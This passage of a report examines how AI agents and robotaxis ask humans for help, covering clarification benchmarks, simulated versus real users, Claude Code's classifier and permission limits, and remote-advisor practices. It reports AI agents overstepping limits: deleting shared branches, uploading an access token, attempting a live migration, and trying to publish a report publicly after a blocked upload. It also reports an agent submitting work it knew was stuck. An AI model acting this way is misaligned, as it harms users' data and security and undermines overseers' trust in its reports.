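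With answers to its questions, Claude Sonnet 4 solved 89% as many problems as it did with the full reports, while Llama 3.1 70B, an older model, solved 54% as many. The largest improvement over working from the summary alone was 74%. The agent was told to ask questions in this part of the experiment, so the results exclude cases where it wouldn't have asked otherwise. The simulated user also knew which files needed changing, which a person reporting a fault often wouldn't know.

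In *LHAW*, Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026) let the agent decide whether to ask questions. They deleted one or two pieces of information, such as a threshold or the location of a file, from tasks in three existing test sets. An AI model that could see the original task answered questions about the deleted text and told the agent to use its judgement on everything else. On MCP-Atlas, whose tasks involve a range of outside tools, Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded on 47% of the incomplete tasks when it couldn't ask and 78% when it could. On office tasks in a simulated software company, the chance to ask added only 4 to 7 percentage points.

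On their programming tasks, from a set called SWE-Bench Pro, the benefit depended heavily on whether the agent asked questions. GPT-5.2 asked in 81% of attempts, and its success rate rose from 69% to 91%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 11%, and its success rate stayed at 79%.

*HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* by Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) describes a harder test. Human annotators put three to five gaps into each of 300 programming and database tasks. For example, one task asks the agent to count "quick" pit stops in motor-racing data without defining "quick". When the agent asked a question, a language model compared it with a list of the gaps and returned the stored answer if one matched. Otherwise, the agent got the reply "irrelevant question". The researchers designed the tasks so that an agent had to fill every gap to pass.

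*AppWorld-UL* (Chen, Trivedi and colleagues, 2026) used 516 everyday tasks in simulated versions of apps such as Amazon and Spotify. An agent might have to return "the shirt I bought last week" for a user who had bought several. In other tasks it had to report that a request was impossible, or get approval before spending more than the user expected. The simulated user had a short list of questions and answers, and deflected any question the list didn't cover.

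| Tasks | Model | Cannot ask | Can ask | Has all the information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCP-Atlas (Pu and colleagues) | Claude Opus 4.5 | 47% | 78% | 100% |
| MCP-Atlas (Pu and colleagues) | GPT-5.2 | 42% | 74% | 100% |
| SWE-Bench Pro (Pu and colleagues) | GPT-5.2 | 69% | 91% | 88% |
| SWE-Bench Pro (Pu and colleagues) | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 79% | 79% | 96% |
| Databases (Trinh and colleagues) | Claude Opus 4.6 | 5% or less | 39% | 91% |
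| Programming (Trinh and colleagues) | Claude Opus 4.6 | 5% or less | 9% | 69% |
| Everyday apps (Chen and colleagues) | GPT-5.5 | Not given | 42% | 78% |

The first six rows count a task as solved if any of three attempts succeeded. The 100% scores for MCP-Atlas in the last column are partly a result of selection, because Pu and colleagues kept only tasks that Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 and a third model had already solved with complete instructions. A fresh attempt might fail on a few of these tasks even with complete instructions. On SWE-Bench Pro, some tasks appear in several incomplete versions, which may be why GPT-5.2 seems to do slightly better with incomplete instructions than with complete ones.

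### Which step fails most often?

An agent can fail to benefit from human help by not asking, asking the wrong question or misusing the answer. Not asking appears to be the most common failure. When Vijayvargiya and colleagues told Claude Sonnet 4 that it could ask if anything was unclear, it still asked no questions for 44% of the vague summaries. Strong encouragement cut that to 18%. Qwen 3 Coder never asked, no matter how strongly they encouraged it.

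More recent models still rarely ask questions. *AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested five models, including two versions of GPT-5.6, in four harnesses (the software that gives a model its tools and manages its work). Across 17,280 runs with unclear or missing information, agents asked roughly 9% to 11% of the time in three harnesses and 27% in the fourth. The choice of harness affected the rate more than the choice of model did.

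The type of missing information matters too. Agents in that experiment succeeded 76.5% of the time with complete instructions, but only 12.5% of the time when Huang and colleagues removed the goal. When they instead removed a rule about what the agent was allowed to do, agents still finished 77.5% of the tasks but broke the rules every time, so none counted as a success.

Nobody answered the agents' questions in these runs. To estimate how much answers would have helped, Huang and colleagues replaced the result of each run in which the agent asked with that agent's average result on the complete task. This raised the success rate from 12.5% to 36.6% when the goal was missing, but only from 0% to 3.2% when a rule was missing. If the agents asked on tasks of average difficulty, they asked about a missing rule in only about 4% of runs. An agent with no goal soon gets stuck, but one that doesn't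 know about a rule can keep working. The test is harsh, since a person who had never heard of the rule might not ask either.

Some gaps become visible only once the work has started. In Trinh and colleagues' database tasks, Claude Opus 4.6's questions covered 61% of the gaps when it could explore the databases, but only 11% when it could read the tasks without opening the databases. Agents also don't always ask about the gaps they notice. In 45% of the failures that the researchers classed as "alignment" failures, Opus 4.6 recognised in its written reasoning that it was stuck, then submitted its work anyway.

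Missed gaps add up quickly when a task has several:

chance of filling every gap = (share of gaps found)ⁿ, where n is the number of gaps

An agent that finds 61% of gaps would fill all four in a typical task on 14% of attempts, and would do so at least once in three attempts 36% of the time. Opus 4.6 passed 39% of the database tasks, so missed gaps could explain most of its shortfall. This estimate is rough because it treats every gap as independent. The same calculation gives less than 1% for GPT-5.4, which passed 17%, so that model must have found its gaps in clusters or guessed some of the answers.

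Bad questions appear to be the next most common failure. In tests by Trinh and colleagues, 26% to 57% of a model's questions matched a real gap, depending on the model and type of task. Vijayvargiya and colleagues found that Deepseek-v2 often asked about details of the code that the user didn't know. Claude Sonnet 4 read the code first and asked only about what it couldn't find there. It got nearly as much information from four questions as Qwen 3 Coder did from six.

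Pu and colleagues also had an AI judge label the faults in attempts where an agent had asked something. The judge criticised the quality of the questions in 45% to 97% of these attempts, mostly because the agent had asked several things at once. This is annoying for the user but doesn't always lead to a wrong result. More seriously, the judge found that agents had asked too little in 21% to 31% of attempts.

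Misused answers are probably the least common of the three. The same judge found that agents failed to use an answer in 7% to 15% of attempts and misread an answer in 8% to 30%. In some cases in *Ambig-SWE*, Qwen 3 Coder was told which files to change and still searched for them again.

That order may not hold for an agent that asks readily. GPT-5.2 asked questions in 97% of its attempts on MCP-Atlas and still scored 26 points lower than it did with complete instructions. Most of that gap must come from incomplete questions, misread answers and ordinary mistakes. No study has counted all three failures on one scale.

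How often an agent asks also depends heavily on how the researchers set up the test. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) used office tasks from Pu and colleagues' collection and found that GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23% and Gemini 3 Flash in none. Pu and colleagues had reported 87%, 79% and 32% for the same models. In another experiment by Pu and colleagues, Sonnet 4.5 asked 266 questions when told that the user was waiting to help, and 124 on the same tasks when told that the user was very busy. Its average gain in partial scores fell from 25.6 points to 16.7.

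### The user who always knows

In every experiment above that supplied answers, the simulated user already had the missing fact and replied at once, so pick-up and orientation time were almost zero. As with the 412 billing accounts, a real responder might have to look for the answer first and could still get it wrong.

This is a sensible way to test an agent because it rules out the user as a cause of failure. Vijayvargiya and colleagues say they were not trying to simulate real users, and accept that their stand-in may be more cooperative than a person. The 31 points Opus 4.5 gained on MCP-Atlas are therefore not an estimate of what a human responder would add.

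Simulated answers also leave out the time a real person would spend giving them. In *AppSci-Bench* (2026), people took over the agent's job and questioned a simulated stakeholder about what to build, typically going back more than 20 times per attempt. Even at a minute each time, that would take a real stakeholder at least 20 minutes, not counting the time to get back to other work. Even so, the participants said their most common error was acting on an unverified assumption or partial information, as agents also do.

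Using several simulators doesn't rule out unrealistic help. *HAS-Bench* (2026) tried four models as the simulated user and found that the agent did better with their participation than alone. The benefit therefore doesn't depend on one model, but all four may be helpful in the same unrealistic way. For *SWE-WhatIf* (2026), people who use coding agents reviewed simulations of themselves. Some found the simulations wordier and more formal than they were, or too ready to keep asking for the same thing.

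### What changes with real people

The largest direct comparison is *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026). The researchers recruited 451 people to play customers in 165 airline and retail tasks. Each participant read a description of what the customer wanted, such as a one-way flight from New York to Seattle, then chatted with a customer-service agent running GPT-5.2. The researchers also ran the same agent on the same tasks with 31 simulated users.

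The agent succeeded in 63.6% of tasks with people and in up to 77.8% with simulated users. It scored higher with most of the general-purpose simulators than with people. Differences in the users' messages help to explain why. About 29% of people's messages were short, compared with 1% of GPT-4o's. A simulated customer tended to give a name, an email address and an order number at the start, while a person might only mention wanting to return something. The agent then had to ask for the rest, and each extra exchange could lead to a misunderstanding.

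*Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) examined who caused the failures. Participants in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria each attempted four of 18 retail tasks with an agent running GPT-4o. The researchers then read 45 failed conversations with people and 45 with simulated users, matched for difficulty. The user was the main cause of failure in 62.2% of the human conversations and 40% of the simulated ones. People misunderstood the agent, were ambiguous or followed only part of their instructions.

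Those percentages describe failed conversations only, so they don't mean that people gave bad answers 62% of the time. The agent's success also varied with who was answering. In the US it succeeded in 50.6% of tasks with speakers of Standard American English and in 39.4% with speakers of African American Vernacular English. The difference remained after the researchers controlled for age, education and experience with AI. A user can supply the right fact and still get a worse result if the agent has more trouble understanding how they write.

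In both studies, people had the facts in front of them and didn't need to remember a project, consult a colleague or work out what they wanted. In the larger study, agents still did worse with people than with most simulated users. A real owner would have to do that work, but would also know more about the task and care more about the result than a paid participant. We can't tell from these experiments which effect is larger.

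There is less evidence from people doing their own kind of work. *Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity* (2026) describes a study in which Kumar and colleagues watched 19 developers use Cursor's coding agent. Some handed over the whole task, while others split it up and worked through the parts with the agent. According to *Agentic Much?* (2026), the second group was more successful. The main barrier was that the agent lacked knowledge specific to the project or known only to the developer, and supplying it improved success. The simulations are meant to capture this effect, but the developers in this study chose their own approach, and the better developers may simply have explained more.

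Owners may also become worse at answering as they delegate more. *(Im)Paired Programming* (2026) compared two groups building a web page feature: one used an agent that wrote the code, and the other used a chatbot but had to write the code themselves. The agent's users completed the first task more accurately, then scored substantially lower on questions about their own code. The study didn't test how well they could answer an agent's questions, but someone who doesn't understand the code will probably need longer to get oriented when the agent asks about it.

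### Do experts get better results?

In Anthropic's analysis of about 400,000 Claude Code sessions, people who knew more about the subject of a task got better results. Claude rated each user's apparent expertise in the task on a five-point scale. Novices' sessions reached "verified success" 15% of the time, compared with 28% to 33% for users rated intermediate or higher. Claude counted a session as a verified success if it judged that the person had achieved their aim and found hard evidence, such as passing tests. Most of the improvement came between novice and intermediate, which suggests that a responder needs a working knowledge of the subject more than mastery of it.

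Experts also recovered from problems more often. Among sessions that ran into trouble, verified success rose from 4% for novices to 15% for experts. Novices gave up without writing any code in 19% of these sessions, compared with 5% to 7% for everyone else.

This doesn't establish that expertise caused the better results. Anthropic compared sessions with the same type of work, estimated value, month and subject, and similar users, which rules out some other explanations. But Claude judged both expertise and success from the same transcript. One sign of expertise was whether the user corrected Claude or Claude corrected the user, so a user may look less expert if a session goes badly for some unrelated reason.

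Experts may also leave more evidence of success because they are more used to running tests and saving their work in ways that Anthropic's classifier detects. The results on a looser measure, at least partial success, fit this explanation. Novices achieved it in 77% of sessions and more expert users in 91% to 92%, a much smaller relative difference than for verified success.

The ratings cover everything a person wrote in a session, including the first instruction. Experts may do better because they leave less out at the start, and so get fewer questions. A smaller study of programmers, *Code with Me or for Me?* (2025), also found that more experienced people produced more correct work and seemed to benefit more from agents, but it has the same limitation. None of these studies ran a direct test, which would send the same question from the same agent to randomly chosen people with different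 levels of knowledge, then compare the work the agent produced using each answer.

### Why is a good answer hard to recognise?

Reviewers can usually judge a remote advisor's answer from a recording of the street, whether the answer identifies a school bus or suggests one of many possible paths. They often have no equivalent way to check an answer given to an AI agent.

One reason is that an open-ended question may have several acceptable answers. In a user study for *Decision-Oriented Programming with Aporia* (2026), developers had to change a website on which every logged-in user could see every paper and all of its data. If an agent asked who should be able to see what, the site's owner could defend several policies. Trinh and colleagues excluded questions like this because every gap in their test had to have a single unambiguous answer.

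That rule makes scoring reliable, but it leaves out much of what makes requests open-ended. In the billing example, such a test could include "Which customers agreed a special price by email?", because somebody knows the answer, but not "Should we honour a low price that we offered by mistake?" The benchmarks therefore provide evidence mainly about questions whose answers are hard to find, rather than questions that somebody has to decide.

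Automatic scoring can be unreliable even when the task looks simple. The customer-service test that Zhou and colleagues used checks whether the final database matches an expected state. Participants judged 70.6% of the conversations it scored as failures to be successful, and 33% of those it scored as successes to be unsuccessful or only partly successful. Zhou and colleagues blame the strict matching, which rejects acceptable solutions that differ from the expected one. But the participants could also be wrong, because a customer who reads that a refund has gone through can't see whether the agent refunded the right item.

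*UpBench* (2025) instead uses expert freelancers, who mark each piece of work against a list of criteria and explain their marks in writing. Broad criteria can allow for several good solutions, but marking each piece takes an expert's time. The marks also apply to the finished work, so a low mark could be due to a bad answer from the user or a mistake the agent made afterwards.

The effects of a bad answer can also take weeks to appear. Suppose the developer in the billing example tells the agent to keep the older record for all 412 accounts. The agent does, and every test passes. The 55 customers with a special price may complain when the next invoice arrives. The 97 who had upgraded might be paying too little, and they have less reason to mention it. The company may not find out until someone in finance asks why revenue is down, by which time other people will have changed the same records.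 Anthropic's data stop at the end of the session, so this session could count as a verified success.

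## What happens when the answer is late or wrong?

A robotaxi checks advice against its live sensor data before acting, and it can pull over if no answer comes. These protections did not stop a car in Austin from following a wrong answer past a school bus, or keep cars in San Francisco from waiting at junctions for late answers. AI agents have similar protections, but these mostly catch technical mistakes. If a person gives an agent the wrong account of what a business wants, the agent may have nothing to check it against.

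### How a robotaxi checks advice

When a Waymo car waited for a cyclist before taking an advisor's suggested path, it only had to detect the cyclist, predict where they were going and compare that with the path, which it does constantly while driving. It could do this without the advisor's reason for choosing the path.

The same check helps when the advisor's information is out of date. Zoox told Senator Markey that its robotaxi would not act on stale guidance that "conflicts with reality or presents a safety risk". May Mobility's system can reject, adjust or delay a suggestion. Motional's cars won't proceed if they detect an object in the path, whatever the advisor suggested, and the company reports no crash or near-miss to which remote help contributed. Waymo told Markey that it confirms with every software release that its system works as designed, which includes refusing unsafe paths.

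The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey reports that all seven companies gave an assurance of this kind. Tesla's letter is vaguer than the others. The company lists limits on speed and acceleration, and checks on the connection and the car's condition, but doesn't say that the car would reject a bad instruction. Tesla's three crashes under remote control suggest that these limits do more to reduce the damage from a mistake than to prevent one.

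None of the companies told Markey how often its cars reject advice, so a clean record like Motional's could mean either that the checks catch bad advice or that advisors rarely give it.

### Why the check missed the school bus

Markey's office argues that the Austin incident casts doubt on the companies' assurances, and asks why the car followed unsafe guidance. Part of the reason is probably that the check suits a different kind of advice. Waymo says in its letter that its system will refuse an unsafe path, but the advisor in Austin answered a question of fact. The car's sensors could confirm that the lane ahead was clear, but the lane should also be clear when traffic has stopped for a school bus, so this didn't show that the car could go. That depended on what the bus's lights and stop arms meant, which was what the car had asked the advisor.

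Waymo's cars sometimes ask when they could confidently carry on, so this one may have had a view of its own. It had already stopped for the bus, after all. How far a "No" should change the car's view depends on how sure it was beforehand:

chance that the signals are active after a "No" = p(1 − r) ÷ [p(1 − r) + (1 − p)r]

Here p is the car's estimate before it asks, and r is the share of such questions that advisors answer correctly. If advisors are right 98% of the time, a "No" reduces an estimate of 50% to 2%. It reduces an estimate of 90% only to about 16%, so the car should stay where it is or ask again. Waymo hasn't published how its system weighs a reply.

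A second advisor would help most in the 90% case. If the second advisor also said "No", and made mistakes independently of the first, the chance would fall from 16% to about 0.4%. The car would need this second opinion only before driving on, since a mistaken "Yes" only makes it wait briefly. The gain would be smaller in practice, because two people looking at the same unclear picture may well make the same mistake.

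Waymo advisors who make a mistake lose their certification immediately and need further training before returning to live work. That may stop the same person from repeating the mistake, but it can't help a car that has already acted on the answer.

### When no answer comes

Waymo, Motional and Nuro say their cars will pull over or otherwise reach a safe state if they lose their connection. Aurora covers more cases, because its trucks respond safely if an advisor fails to reply "for whatever reason". A rule that applies only to lost connections won't move a car out of the road if it is still connected but waiting for an answer from an overworked team.

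Markey's office also objects that pulling over assumes the car can do so without guidance. The objection is fair, though it applies to some requests more than others. A car that requests help with a traffic light can usually still reach the kerb, but one hemmed in by cones and parked lorries may have nowhere to go, and may have requested help for that reason.

The San Francisco power cut of 20 December 2025 delayed answers to many cars at once. Waymo (2026), in a filing to California's utilities regulator, explains that a car requesting confirmation at a dark traffic signal waits until an advisor has dealt with the request, which normally happens quickly. At about 5 p.m., requests began to arrive much faster than usual and replies slowed. Some cars stayed at the junctions and added to the congestion. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 p.m.

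Between noon and 11 p.m., Waymo logged 1,593 stops of two minutes or more in the affected area, where 829 of its cars had operated. The count includes stops caused by ordinary traffic as well as those caused by the signals. After more than 96% of the stops, the car drove on by itself, and people retrieved the remaining cars. SFCTA reports over 1,500 stalled robotaxis, but that figure probably counts stops, not cars. It also reports that Waymo cars blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation fire that had caused the power cut. Waymo declined to tell the city's supervisors how long its disabled cars had obstructed traffic.

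Less than three weeks after that filing, Waymo told Markey that its cars resolve the vast majority of requests before an advisor answers. Both statements can be true. A lorry blocking a lane usually moves, so a waiting car often gets the information it needs, but another minute of watching a dead traffic light tells it very little. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but the ones that asked for confirmation depended on a person. Because they all had the same problem, they needed answers at the same time.

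Waymo now gets an alert when requests about dead traffic signals suddenly increase, and it can mark an area as having no power so that its cars send fewer requests. Zoox monitors how busy its advisors are across its centres, and can bring in more staff, move requests to another centre or reduce the number of robotaxis available.

Asking less often shortens the queue but removes a human check at some junctions. Police had to direct traffic during the December power cut, and a car that detects the lights are out must still recognise the officer. Hogan reports in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* that Waymo issued a recall in November 2026, partly because its cars still had trouble at junctions where people were directing traffic.

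A car can't wait forever, because once its battery is flat it can no longer pull over. *Dead Waymo Robotaxi Batteries Left Cars Stranded In San Francisco Traffic Jam* (Trock, 2026) describes Waymo cars that idled in holiday gridlock until their batteries ran out, then blocked traffic for hours.

### Checking an answer given to an AI agent

An agent can test some answers much as a car tests a path. If a user says a program's settings are in a certain folder, the agent can look there. If a user says how to fix a fault, the agent can make the change and run the project's automated tests. The tests help only if they stay intact. According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code's classifier blocks attempts to delete security tests or force them to pass.

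Previews show a person what an answer will lead to before anything changes. In Plan Mode, the user can edit Claude's plan before approving it. Claude Code's classifier blocks a forced deletion if the command refers to a folder by a label and the classifier can't determine which folder that is. The agent can then try again with the folder's full name. Before running a command that would discard uncommitted work, Claude Code checks whether there is any and passes the result to the classifier.

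Checks like these may or may not catch a bad answer about the 412 billing accounts, depending on what they compare. Suppose the developer tells the agent to keep the older record in every account, which is wrong for 152 of them.

| Check | What it would catch | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Test that each account ends up with one plan | Accounts with two plans or none | All 152 wrong prices |
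| Preview that compares each price with the last invoice | Most of the 152, if the invoices were right | Whether the company meant to change a price |
| Moving ten accounts first | Probably some wrong prices, if somebody looks for them | Possibly every special price |
| Backup of the old records | Nothing, though the company could restore the records | Invoices already sent and payments already taken |

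A random sample of ten accounts would include at least one wrong price more than 99% of the time. But there is about a 23% chance that it would include none of the 55 accounts with a special price agreed by email. Somebody also has to recognise a wrong price, and the developer who gave the answer may not.

The comparison with invoices is the strongest of these checks because an invoice is a separate record of what the customer pays. No such record exists for whether the company should honour a low price it offered by mistake. The head of finance decides that, and the decision defines the correct result. If the head of finance says yes believing that five customers are affected, when the real number is 50, the agent can carry out the instruction perfectly and every test will pass. Showing the number of customers and the monthly cost before the agent acts might make the head of finance reconsider,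 but it couldn't prove the answer wrong.

Backups and reversible steps limit the damage, though usually only for a while. If the company restores last week's billing records, it also loses a week of genuine changes, such as new customers and cancellations. Some actions can't be reversed. Anthropic graded harm in Claude Code sessions from 0 to 10, with 0 for a fully reversible action on the user's own machine, such as overwriting a scratch file, and 10 for irreversible harm across a company, such as leaking all its source code.

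### Harm after a person approved

Anthropic's gradings are also some evidence that people approve actions that turn out to be harmful. In 6.3% of flagged manual-approval sessions, there was serious, unrequested harm, meaning a score of 7 or more on this scale. The rate was higher than in auto mode at every severity level Anthropic tested.

These figures are totals, and Anthropic does not describe the individual sessions. A harmful action in a manual session may have run without the user clicking "approve", because many users have rules that let some commands run without a prompt. Users may have approved some of the harmful actions, but the totals don't show how often.

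Anthropic's internal incident log includes cases of agents deleting branches from a shared server, uploading an engineer's access token to an internal computing cluster, and trying to run a migration, a change to how data is stored, on a live database. Anthropic attributes all three to agents taking initiative that the user had not intended, and doesn't say whether anyone had approved the actions. Engineers can often restore a deleted branch from a colleague's copy, and they can cancel and replace a token, but a bad migration may corrupt records that customers are using.

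The Austin case is much better documented. The NTSB has published the car's question, the advisor's reply and what the car did next. A similar record for an AI agent would have to include the prompt as the user saw it, the answer, the damage and some account of what the user believed they were approving, since they may have meant something different from what the agent did.

### When can an agent safely wait?

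An agent that stops before it has changed anything usually does no harm beyond the delay, but stopping halfway is riskier. For example, if the agent has moved 200 of the 412 accounts to the new billing system and both systems are sending invoices, a customer who cancels in one may still get a bill from the other.

The developer can avoid this by keeping the old system in charge until the agent has copied and checked every account, then switching them all at once. If the agent stops partway through the copying, the company still has one working system. Databases offer a small-scale version called a transaction, a group of changes that take effect together or not at all. Waiting overnight for an answer in the middle of a transaction is a bad idea, though, because the transaction can lock records that other people need.

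Claude Code's classifier blocks migrations on live systems by default, so the agent should normally need the user's permission before starting one. But an approval normally covers only the action the user named, so the classifier may block a later step. A user who approves the first step and goes to lunch could return to find the migration half finished. To prevent this, the user can say at the start that the approval also covers the later steps.

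Deadlines make waiting risky in another way, because doing nothing also has consequences. If a supplier's quote expires at midnight, an agent that waits for an answer until morning has in effect turned it down. Whether the agent should guess depends on a comparison:

guess if: chance of being wrong × cost of putting it right < cost of waiting

For example, suppose an agent is 80% sure which folder to use, and moving the files later would take ten minutes. Guessing would add an average of two minutes of work, while waiting for the user to return in the morning could delay the task by 15 hours, so the agent should guess. Guessing about customers' prices is much harder to justify, since having to issue refunds and apologies is worse than the delay. If the company has to send invoices that night, the agent may also be able to hold back the 412 disputed ones and send the rest.

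The comparison relies on the agent's estimate of its own uncertainty, which may be wrong. For actions that could do serious damage, a fixed rule is safer, and Claude Code has several. One is that it returns to permission prompts after the classifier blocks three actions in a row or 20 in total, and users can't change these limits. If the user approves the action in the prompt, auto mode resumes and the classifier goes back to deciding what to allow. After 20 blocks, the user might do better to find out why the agent keeps trying things it isn't allowed to do.

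When nobody is available to answer, Claude Code treats silence as a refusal. If an unattended run reaches either limit, the blocked action doesn't run, but Claude continues with the rest of the task. Claude Code also refuses an action if Anthropic's server was supposed to review it but returned no verdict. Refusing protects whatever the action would have changed, but the result may still be bad if later steps depend on the missing one. For example, an agent that couldn't copy the last 50 accounts might still email the customers that the move is complete.

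An agent may also work around an obstacle by itself, and its workaround can be worse than waiting. Anthropic describes a case in which Claude could not upload a report to an internal drive and tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site instead. A classifier blocked the attempt, and the user had to decide what to do next.

Users can also set limits in advance. If a user tells Claude to wait for their review before deploying, the classifier blocks deployment until the user lifts the limit, even if Claude decides the review has happened. But the classifier rereads the instruction from the conversation each time, so the limit can be lost if Claude Code condenses earlier messages to save space in a long session. Anthropic therefore recommends a permanent rule in the settings for anything that must never run without the user.

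## Can open-ended requests be narrowed, and who should answer them?

An AI agent can narrow an open-ended request by doing more research before it asks. This works well for facts, such as the price a customer has been paying. It works much less well when the answer depends on what a company wants or who has the authority to decide. In those cases, who the agent asks matters more than how it words the request.

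### One billing question, written three ways

Take the agent that found two active plans on each of 412 billing accounts. It could send a bare question:

> 412 accounts have two active plans with different prices. Which one should I keep?

The developer who reads this question has to find out nearly everything. Getting back into the project might take 10 to 15 minutes, and tracing where the duplicates came from would take longer. The words "which one" also falsely imply that a single rule suits every account. But the question is plainly incomplete, so the developer can at least tell that there is work to do.

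The agent could offer options instead:

> 412 accounts have two active plans with different prices. Which should I keep?
>
> A. The older plan (recommended, because it matches the latest invoice for most accounts)
>
> B. The newer plan

A developer can read this in a few seconds and answer it with one click. The recommendation is literally true, but "most" means 260 of the 412 accounts, so a developer who accepts it puts the other 152 on the wrong price. The options save orientation time mainly by making orientation seem unnecessary. A developer who checks first will need nearly as long as with the bare question, because the list contains so little evidence.

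A short brief gives the developer more to work with:

> 412 accounts have two active plans with different prices. I compared both plans with each customer's latest invoice. For 260 accounts, the invoice matches the older plan, and a data import on 3 March created the newer one. For 97, it matches the newer plan, because the customers upgraded and nobody closed the old plan. For the other 55, it matches neither, and I don't know why. I suggest keeping the plan that matches the invoice, and holding back the 55 until finance decides. If I hear nothing, I'll leave all 412 in the old system and move the other accounts. I'll keep copies of both plans for 90 days so that we can reverse the change, but we can't recall invoices that have gone out, and the next ones go out on 1 April.

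Most people could read this in about half a minute. It replaces much of the search through logs and invoices, and its default is safe if the developer has gone home.

Checking the brief takes longer than reading it. If the agent had sorted 10% of the accounts wrongly, the developer would have a 65% chance of finding at least one mistake by opening 10 accounts at random, and an 88% chance by opening 20. At a minute each, this would take 10 to 20 minutes, much of the time the brief saved.

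The brief can also contain a hidden false premise. Suppose the company's software produces each invoice from the newest plan. Accounts affected by the 3 March import would then show the wrong price on any later invoice, and comparing plans with invoices would make that price look correct. Someone who had worked on the billing system might ask when the latest invoices went out, but others would probably accept the comparison because it looked careful.

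These times are estimates. Most of the experiments on agents' questions used simulated users who needed no time to get oriented, so they can't show which wording works best with real people. The remote-driving study by Schrank and colleagues comes closer to showing this, and it found that the display that slowed people down also reduced collisions. If written requests work similarly, the best wording may not be the quickest to answer.

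### When the list leaves out the right answer

Whoever writes the options largely decides what the responder will consider. In the billing example, the best approach is to treat different groups of accounts differently, but the two-option list leaves that out. A free-text field helps only if the responder realises that something is missing. Every list should probably include "I don't know" and "someone else should decide", because a responder without those choices may pick one of the others just to let the work continue.

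The wording of the options affects the answer even when the options are complete. "Keep the older plan" sounds like leaving things as they are, but for 97 of the accounts it would cancel the customer's upgrade. A developer would be much less likely to click on an option labeled "cancel the customer's upgrade."

A robotaxi's questions can have this problem too. If the car in Austin had asked separately about the school bus and its signals, the advisor would have had to consider each.

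A recommendation can improve a request if the agent is usually right, but then the person's reply may add very little. Whether asking beats letting the agent choose depends on a comparison:

asking helps if: chance the agent is wrong × share of wrong choices the person corrects > chance the agent is right × share of right choices the person overturns

Suppose the agent is wrong 10% of the time. Anthropic's testers refused 13.6% of dangerous commands, and in ordinary use people refuse about 3% of all prompts. At those rates, in every 100 requests, a person would correct about 1.4 wrong choices and overturn 2.7 right ones, so asking for approval would make the results slightly worse. People may consider a recommendation about prices more carefully than a shell command, and one bad approval can do far more harm than several needless refusals. Still, a company that hasn't measured these rates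 can't assume that an approval step helps.

Anthropic's classifier doesn't see the agent's explanations, so they can't sway it, but a well-written brief could sway a human responder. For expensive decisions, a company could show the responder the evidence first and reveal the agent's recommendation only after they have chosen. This takes longer, so it wouldn't be worth doing for minor questions such as which folder to use.

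The agent can also split a request. After it compares the invoices, 357 of the 412 accounts (87%) fit a simple rule, as long as the invoices are right. The other 55 raise questions for two different people. Somebody in sales can say whether the company promised these customers a special price, which is now a narrow question because the answer is in an email. The head of finance can say whether the company will honour a price offered by mistake. That question is shorter than before but just as open-ended, because the agent can't find out through research what the company would prefer.

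### How robotaxi companies prepare their advisors

Robotaxi companies work hard to ensure that a stranger can answer a narrow request correctly. According to Waymo's letter to Markey, applicants take tests of colour vision and spatial recognition, and must have at least five years of clean driving history. Their training includes lectures on how the driving system works, time watching experienced advisors, simulations that replay recorded events, and supervised work with the live tools.

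Advisors must then pass a test for each type of request before they can answer it. Waymo's software gives each advisor access only to the tools they have qualified to use, and advisors can't change those settings. Team leads review a sample of answers and hold monthly coaching sessions. Everyone has to requalify every six months, and an advisor who makes a mistake loses certification immediately.

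The other companies' programmes are similar but differ somewhat in how they treat mistakes. Motional trains its advisors for about 60 days, partly on a closed course. May Mobility starts with a multi-day "bootcamp" and scored simulations, then moves trainees to supervised work with real vehicles, first on private roads. When an advisor handles a request badly, the company turns the event into a new simulation and counsels the advisor individually. It dismisses advisors whose mistakes persist or are serious enough. Tesla audits randomly chosen requests and takes staff off duty for coaching if they lack particular knowledge.

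Aurora also investigates how an error happened and may change its tools or procedures. This seems the most useful of these responses, since a confusing screen or badly worded question will still be there for the next advisor unless it is fixed. Waymo's letter describes retraining the person but doesn't mention rewording the question.

Scoring people on handling time as well as correctness could encourage them to rush. The effect depends on how much each counts, which Waymo doesn't disclose. None of the seven companies' letters gives a pass rate for training or an error rate for live requests, so outsiders can see how much preparation advisors get but not how well it works.

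An outside audit like Waymo's can show that a company follows sensible procedures, but not how often its advisors are right. The wrong answer in Austin came in January 2026, after the audit. The auditor, TÜV SÜD, spent several days at one of Waymo's sites watching training and daily work, and compared what it found with the best practice published in 2023 by the Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium, an industry group. Aurora, a member, says it "led the charge" in the group to define remote assistance, so the companies being judged had a large part in writing the standard.

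### Does an advisor need a US driving licence?

Waymo's advisors in the Philippines hold Philippine rather than US driving licences. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey found that Waymo was the only company of the seven with a substantial share of advisors who lack a US licence. It argues that a foreign licence is no substitute because the rules of the road differ. Waymo says it trains these advisors on local road rules, requires upper-intermediate English, and continuously checks that their licences are valid.

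A licence shows that somebody once passed a test of road rules and car handling, but a remote advisor needs to know only the rules. Motional exempts a few advisors who can't get a licence because of a physical disability, which need not stop them from judging a street scene. Aurora says it requires a licence so that it can inspect an advisor's driving record. Neither argument settles whether advisors with US licences answer better. Waymo scores its advisors on correctness, so it could settle much of the dispute by publishing error rates for advisors with and without US licences on the same types of request.

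Part of the dispute is about jobs. SEIU, a trade union that sponsored a California bill on the subject, argues that robotaxis are replacing human drivers in the United States, so robotaxi companies should create their new jobs there too. This is a serious argument, but it doesn't depend on how well workers in Manila score on tests.

California considered several versions of a licence rule for remote assistants and chose a mild one. California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* explains that the department originally proposed requiring a permit for each assistant. It dropped the idea because assistants don't perform the driving task and because frequent staff turnover would make issuing permits a burden. Sidley's *California Finalizes a New Regulatory Regime for Testing and Deploying Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) reports that assistants must still hold a valid driving licence, while only remote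 drivers need a permit. Neither account makes clear whether a Philippine licence is enough.

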